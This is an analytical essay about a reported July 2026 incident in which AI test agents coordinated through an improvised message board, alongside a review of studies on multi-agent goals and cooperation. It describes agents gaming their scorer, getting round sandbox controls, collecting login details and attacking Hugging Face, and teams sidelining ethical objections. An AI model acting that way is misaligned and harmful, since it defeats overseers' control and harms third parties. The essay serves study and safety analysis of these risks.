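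The best evidence on what the agents wanted comes from 100 that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Reviewing agents listed the reasons for joining that each one gave in its reasoning, and an agent could have several. The investigators didn't have time to check the results in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
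| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting infrastructure or login details to share | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the collective | 21 |

Almost every agent had a reason connected with passing an exercise, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. In this they seem much like the passengers who all want their train to leave. Their shared aim also helps explain why they worked together so readily, since a general way to satisfy the scorer would have helped all of them.

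The sacrifices are harder to explain in this way. Agents with poor prospects took risks so that agents with better prospects could pass, much as a high-cost firm in the experiment proposed for pricing agents would give up its customers for the good of the pair. When an unpoisoned agent asked about using an untested trick, another warned it not to because its clean record was too valuable. A single agent trying to get as many passes as possible would have distributed the risks in much the same way.

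But each volunteer wrote about the value of helping its peers, so the individual agents had this goal, not only the group. Similarly, family members who all want one another to be safe may take risks for one another without the family having a further goal. The agents may have learned in training to value helping their peers. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could have led them to treat requests on the board as instructions.

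Projects also continued after individual agents had gone. PHASEONE10841 handed its research to a successor, and D stepped in when B went missing. The evidence for a group goal would be stronger if a project had continued after every member lost interest in it, as in the example of the online shop whose agents kept following an old note.

The sharp fall in activity on 12 July does not settle whether the group's purpose existed only in its leaders. At around 01:30, when activity fell, the attack's eleven most important coordinators had either stopped running or were about to. A purpose that existed only in them would explain the fall, but a large share of the other agents stopped at the same time, probably because something outside the group shut them down, so there would have been fewer messages anyway. The attack had also produced little that helped with the scorer. On 13 July a new coordinator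 was active, and the remaining agents had turned to another target. Later agents found the board again and adopted its system of signatures.

A better test would have been to post convincing proof that the scorer accepted any correct flag. If the agents had then submitted their flags and stopped, the attack would have been a means of passing. If they had kept collecting login details, they would have been pursuing access for its own sake, a goal that a group might develop by pooling what every task needs. The one hint about the likely result is that the main coordinator, which had hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the exercises, seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection, but its record ends soon afterwards.

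Nobody outside OpenAI can run the test on the model that did most of the work, because the company has deactivated and encrypted it. An experimenter could run a similar test on GPT-5.6 Sol or another company's agents. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents have improvised boards too, so the behaviour isn't peculiar to one model.

On this evidence, the agents most likely shared a goal that nobody had assigned to them and that grew stronger as they talked. Treating the group as one agent helps to explain who took the risks, but it would lead an observer to expect far less duplicated work and far fewer quarrels than there were. Researchers could use Jørgensen and colleagues' causal test to weigh what this view explains against what it gets wrong, but they would have to rerun the group.

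### Competing interpretations

The least dramatic interpretation is that this was ordinary cheating on a very large scale. OpenAI names cheating as a primary driver and compares it to a program that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to go round in circles collecting points. It also found that complex cheating became more common and earned rewards during a training run that contributed to the main model. Cheating explains well how the incident began, but less well why agents damaged their own chances of a reward, unless their training in teamwork had also taught them to value other agents' success. OpenAI says that some agents stopped reasoning about their own exercises and began to pursue whatever might be useful to the collective.

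Baronchelli accepts that the group could know and do things its members couldn't alone, but he calls this coordination rather than an awakening. He compares it to a bureaucracy, which remembers things through its documents and procedures. In his view, no new mind appeared, and the agents never adopted a goal opposed to the one people had given them, but pursued that goal with "extreme and destructive literalness". He wrote this before the investigators published their report, and the claim of literalness now looks doubtful. The agents knew that their instructions ruled out any method except the specified weakness, so they weren't taking those instructions literally. They kept the aim of passing and dropped the conditions attached to it. His broader point, that organised action doesn't require a new mind, has held up better.

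The philosopher Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, goes further and argues that the agents created a social entity, which he calls the Board to distinguish it from the software that carried the messages. The Board outlasted individual members, contained different roles and gave agents reasons to act. He uses the term self-transcendence for the process in which agents create an order by interacting and then encounter it as though it came from outside. His clearest example is the agent KAM1196A, which had helped to create the expectation that agents keep their promises before another agent used that expectation against it.

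Grinbaum compares the Board to queues and markets, which constrain the people who make them up. He doesn't claim that it was a person or met the usual conditions for a group agent. The comparison seems apt, but it also shows why his account leaves the question of goals open, since a queue can make someone wait for an hour without having a goal. The Board's authority was also uneven, as agents broke holds and ignored requests to pause.

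The phrase "Hermon moment" refers to the way people retell such events. In an ancient Jewish text, two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon to carry out a forbidden plan together. Grinbaum says that people trying to make sense of thousands of small interactions tend to look for a founding scene like this one and a leader to blame. Within days, news reports were calling the agents a "swarm" and a "hive mind". PHASEONE10841's first message could easily become the founding scene, though it was only a request for help. Grinbaum worries that blaming a "rogue collective" would reduce scrutiny of the people who built and supervised the agents.

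OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", evidence that agents can now get round technical controls, collaborate through channels nobody approved and take dangerous actions that no human directed. That evidence holds whether the goal belonged to the group or to its members. OpenAI has some interest in presenting the danger as industry-wide, and it says that other developers' models will soon be as capable, but its own timeline supports the warning. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, nine days after the agents had found a way in.

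## Whether a network's goal would conflict with human interests

The agents in July 2026 were trying to pass their exercises, which is a harmless goal. Their methods caused harm, much of it to Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test. Whether a network's goal conflicts with human interests therefore depends partly on whose interests we consider.

### Three standards that can disagree

Suppose a landlord uses a group of AI agents to let flats. The developer has instructed the agents to obey the law and never lie, and the landlord wants as much rent as possible. The agents discover that rents stay higher if some flats stand empty for a month, so they leave some empty. This follows the developer's instructions and pleases the landlord, but people looking for homes are worse off. If the agents instead filled the flats at lower rents, the public would benefit, but the landlord could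 fairly complain.

Serving even one person can be difficult, because what he asks for may conflict with his interests. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. An agent that orders cigarettes at the request of a smoker who is trying to quit follows his instructions but harms his interests.

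Großmann also warns against deciding what counts as a conflict after seeing the outcome. If an AI system had invented the transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2000, people would reasonably have thought it was doing what they wanted. If transformers later caused a disaster, someone could then call the same system misaligned. It's better to decide beforehand whose interests count and over what period. A network's goal conflicts with those interests if the people concerned get less of what they need when the network achieves more of its goal.

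A network may change what people want, which would make a conflict harder to detect. If moderation bots gradually shifted users' opinions until the users approved of the bots, a survey would show no conflict. Researchers would need to ask users whether they approved of how the bots had changed their minds.

### How loyal agents can harm all their users

Suppose ten people each have an AI agent that books their doctor's appointments. An agent can book a spare appointment in case the first turns out to be inconvenient. The spare is worth 1 to the agent's own user, but it makes everyone wait longer, which costs each of the ten users 0.2. The agent's user still gains 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so a loyal agent will book it. If all ten agents do the same, each user ends up with

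1 − (10 × 0.2) = −1

If no agent had booked a spare, every user would have been better off, at 0. But if only one agent stops, its user loses the benefit of 1 and is still harmed by the other nine spares, ending up at −1.8, so no agent that acts only in its own user's interest will stop first.

The size of the group also matters, even though the agents behave the same way in every case. With four users, each would end up at 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so a developer who tested the agents in groups of four would conclude that they did some good. With five users the benefit disappears, and with more than five every user ends up worse off.

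An agent that cared equally about all ten users wouldn't book a spare, because a spare brings a benefit of 1 but does harm totaling 2. Its own user might reasonably object that the agent wasn't putting them first. The agents that book spares therefore do what their users want but make the group worse off. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues more generally that an AI system can meet its specification perfectly and still take part in something harmful.

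The damage can be greater when the users are rivals. The SIPRI essay describes a hypothetical case in which two states use AI agents for cyberattack and cyberdefence. The attacking agent learns that bolder attacks succeed more often, and the defending agent learns that retaliating works better than waiting. Each agent serves its own state, but together they escalate a conflict that neither state may have wanted.

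### Agents that share a lake

The arithmetic shows only that loyal agents can harm everyone they serve, not that real AI agents would. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they would, using a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, and then they talk. The remaining stock doubles, up to the 100-ton limit, so the agents can take 10 tons each every month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good.

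GPT-4o, the best model, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs across this scenario and two similar ones, and most models never did. Adding a newcomer told to care only about its own profit cut GPT-4o's figure to 33.3%. Letting agents talk reduced overuse by 21%, and prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did helped groups last longer.

These failures differ a little from the spare appointments, since even a selfish agent loses if the fish run out. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of them to the models being unable to work out the long-term effects of their actions. If they are right, more capable models should fail less often.

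A more recent experiment gives only limited support to that hope. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harder version of the fishery where each agent needed seven units of fish per round to survive. When there was plenty for everyone, no agent starved in 52.5% of runs. This rose to 75.0% when the agents could write and vote on laws, though the improvement could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could support only four agents, almost every group failed, with or without laws.

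A group could sometimes have saved itself by expelling a member. Agents often proposed this and then voted it down. Rehm varied when the expulsion would happen under one such law. The law passed 8% of the time if a preview named an agent who would have to leave at once, but 55% of the time if the expulsion would come in a later round and the preview showed no victim. Letting voters read the full law didn't remove the difference. A group of agents may therefore adopt a rule that hurts someone mainly because no victim is visible when they vote, which is worrying for people outside the group.

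Some evidence points the other way. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had recent models play it repeatedly and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Cooperation is easier there than at the lake, because a player always knows who betrayed it and can respond. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) points to other experiments in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably lead to cooperation, and capable models failed to coordinate even when they would have lost nothing by doing so.

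Cooperation between agents isn't always good for people, either. The pricing agents cooperated well enough to keep their prices high, so their customers paid more.

### Whether a group keeps its members' morals

*MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a group's moral views follow from those of its members. Six models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated how strongly they agreed with 90 moral statements on a seven-point scale, including some about harming a few people for the greater good. Each model answered alone and then in groups of six, where agents could read one another's answers over four rounds. For most models, the groups' answers differed from those the model gave alone, and were often closer to the ends of the scale. Agents commonly gave in to peer pressure, and a supervising agent couldn't reliably steer them.

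Groups may still be predictable, since someone who had noticed that they tend to exaggerate could probably make a decent guess about the next one. It's also unclear how well the ratings measure morals. When the researchers reversed both the statement and the answer scale, which should have left the scores unchanged, most models' scores on causing harm shifted a great deal.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that discussing moral dilemmas in groups of three made models more willing to judge an action by its total benefit. The paper raises the possibility that a group of medical agents would be willing to sacrifice one patient for the sake of several, which is not what most patients expect of a doctor.

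Agents' behavior at work matters more than their opinions about dilemmas. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model. The models were mostly Claude models from Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. Ten of the twelve tasks were requests to a consultancy, based on cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies. One client was a bank that wanted higher profits, which a real lender had achieved through discriminatory lending.

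With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics, as measured by the principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. Human raters scored 74 of the proposals for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, without knowing their source. The teams' proposals averaged 0.38, and the single agents' averaged 0.72. Single agents also refused more tasks, but this explained only about 22% of the gap.

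The teams went wrong in ordinary ways. They divided up the work, so an agent preparing financial projections might never consider who could get hurt. Some agents with broader roles did object by email, but the others ignored them, carried on with their own tasks and left them out of later emails. A team could therefore stop taking ethical concerns into account without any member deciding that it should.

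With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in the consultancy fell from 0.483 to 0.045, and the gap in a task about treating patients for sepsis also almost closed. In a third task, recommending news articles, both single agents and teams behaved better, but the gap between them did not shrink. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for OpenAI's models. So dividing work among agents doesn't always make their behaviour worse, but a developer can't assume that a better model will prevent this when it does happen.

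Adding agents with safety instructions to a group may not make the group safer. In *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a larger share of these agents reduced harmful group behaviour in English but increased it in Japanese, though the increase occurred in only one of three models.

Großmann admits that none of the studies he reviews, including the one by Shen and colleagues, shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they met. The groups may therefore have only revealed faults their members already had, but those faults would still matter to a company that had tested each agent alone and missed them. The teams served their client better and the public worse. This is a conflict of interests, but it didn't come from a goal the teams developed themselves, because the client had given them their goal.

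### Why an undesigned goal might be dangerous

Developers can test the goals they mean to give a system, but they can't test a goal they don't know about. If a group of agents unexpectedly starts collecting passwords, nobody will have worked out beforehand what the agents would do to get one, or when they would have enough.

This shows that the goal is unchecked, not that it is harmful. For example, a network of agents might develop a habit of tidying up old files and find another way to do it whenever someone blocked the first, and its users might welcome this. Goals that nobody designed can grow out of tasks that people set, and those goals usually involve resources that people also use, such as computing time and logins. They are therefore less strange than goals picked at random, but the network will more often need the same resources as people do.

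The second argument is that more resources make almost any goal easier to reach, as more computing time did for the university's agents. A network could therefore come into conflict with people over resources even if it had no goal of harming them.

The strength of this argument depends on the goal. A network that has to produce an exam timetable by Friday gains little from a second data centre, and nothing once the timetable is finished. The argument is stronger for goals that have no end, such as earning as much as possible, and for goals that a network can never be sure it has reached. The July agents couldn't find out what the scorer would accept, so they always had a reason to break into one more place.

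### Why it might not be

People and companies are part of most networks and can leave. Customers who are irritated by a group of travel agents will book elsewhere. A network also depends on people for electricity, repairs and money, which gives it a reason to keep them satisfied. But leaving alone can make each person worse off, even when everyone would gain from leaving together. In the doctors' example, a user who told her agent to stop booking spares would drop from −1 to −1.8. Ending the practice would take an agreement among the ten users or a rule from the surgery.

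The engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether such a network would have a goal of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each with a limited task and limited resources. One might translate documents, another design bridges, another check the designs and another develop new services. Together they could do everything people wanted from a superintelligent machine, but combining them wouldn't create a single agent by default. Drexler accepted that people could build dangerous agents, but argued that they didn't have to.

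Drexler is right that many parts can do a great deal without sharing a goal, as the internet does. But the actor and the critic show that combining parts can give the whole a goal that neither part has. The July agents also complicate his argument, since on paper each was fairly close to a bounded service. His argument works best for services that can't do anything outside their task, and companies are now selling agents precisely because agents aren't limited in this way.

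Another hope is that agents will keep one another in check. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) observes that human institutions separate duties so that they don't have to rely on everyone being trustworthy. For example, the person who approves a payment isn't the one who requested it. The paper argues that groups of AI agents can also behave reliably with unreliable members, for example if each agent can access only the information its role requires.

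This seems promising, but it only works if the checker actually examines the work. In the software teams that Shen and colleagues studied, reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work. One reviewer had written a fairly balanced program for ranking news, then approved a colleague's plan that favoured misinformation. The July agents' occasional vetoes didn't stop the attack either.

Heylighen and the other global-brain theorists are more optimistic. They expect a worldwide network of people and machines to benefit both, since the people are part of it. But being part of a network doesn't guarantee that it will serve people's interests. Hammond and colleagues list many risks from groups of AI agents, but they say that they almost entirely leave out the possible benefits, such as greater robustness and help with cooperation. Their list therefore can't show whether such groups will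 do more harm than good.

### Harm without a goal

A network doesn't need a goal to do great damage, as the flash crash of 2010 showed. Großmann gives the example of software that sends police wherever they have recorded the most crime. More officers in an area record more crime there, so the software sends even more officers. This feedback can keep concentrating police in the same area even if they accurately record crime wherever they go.

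Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower kind of harm in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI takes over more of the work, institutions will have less reason to care what people want. People could gradually lose their influence, perhaps permanently, without any AI system trying to take it.

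A network can do harm without a goal, but having one could make it harder to stop. During the 2010 crash, an exchange briefly halted trading, and prices soon began to recover. No algorithm was trying to keep prices falling. A network with the goal of lowering share prices would have treated the halt as an obstacle and perhaps moved to another exchange. It might also have behaved normally while regulators were watching.

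Processes without a goal can also be hard to stop. A company that refused to replace its staff with AI might lose business to one that replaced them, and the companies that gained could lobby against any limits. But this resistance comes from people and companies whose interests are fairly easy to work out, and a law that applied to all of them could change what was profitable. A network with a goal of its own might look for a way round the law.

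A goal can sometimes make a network easier to stop, because the network may quit once it achieves the goal. Proof that the scorer would accept any correct flag might have ended the July attack sooner than another security barrier would have.

### What it would take to cause a catastrophe

A conflict would become a catastrophe only if four conditions held for the same network. The network would have to be capable of enormous harm, persist long enough to do it, and have resources such as computers that its opponents couldn't simply switch off. The people trying to stop it would also have to fail.

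A catastrophe requires all four conditions, so it is less likely than any one of them, but how much less likely depends on how they are connected. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each condition has a 30% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. But a very capable network would probably be better at surviving, getting hold of computers and avoiding its opponents. If capability has a 30% chance and each of the others has an 80% chance once the earlier ones are in place, the chance of all four is 0.3 × 0.8³, or about 15%. People who disagree about the danger may disagree mainly about whether capability makes the other three conditions likely.

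The July agents only partly met these conditions. They had some capability and persistence, but they ran on models that OpenAI controlled, so the company could shut them down once it realised what they were doing.

It isn't clear how much more capable a group is than its members. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites results from Anthropic suggesting that coordinated agents find about as many security flaws as agents working alone when both process the same amount of text. The foundation thinks real attacks probably benefit more from coordination, and notes that the July agents used methods others had posted on the board and might have failed without them.

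The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February, considered the danger that AI systems might escape human control with no clear way to regain it. It concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also warned that models had become better at detecting when they were being tested, so developers might miss dangerous abilities.

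The July incident, five months later, is consistent with that conclusion, since the agents got out of their isolated computers but didn't stay beyond OpenAI's reach. It also exposed a gap in testing. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, current evaluations don't measure what groups of agents can do or are inclined to do. A company could test single copies of a model extensively and still not know how many copies would behave together.
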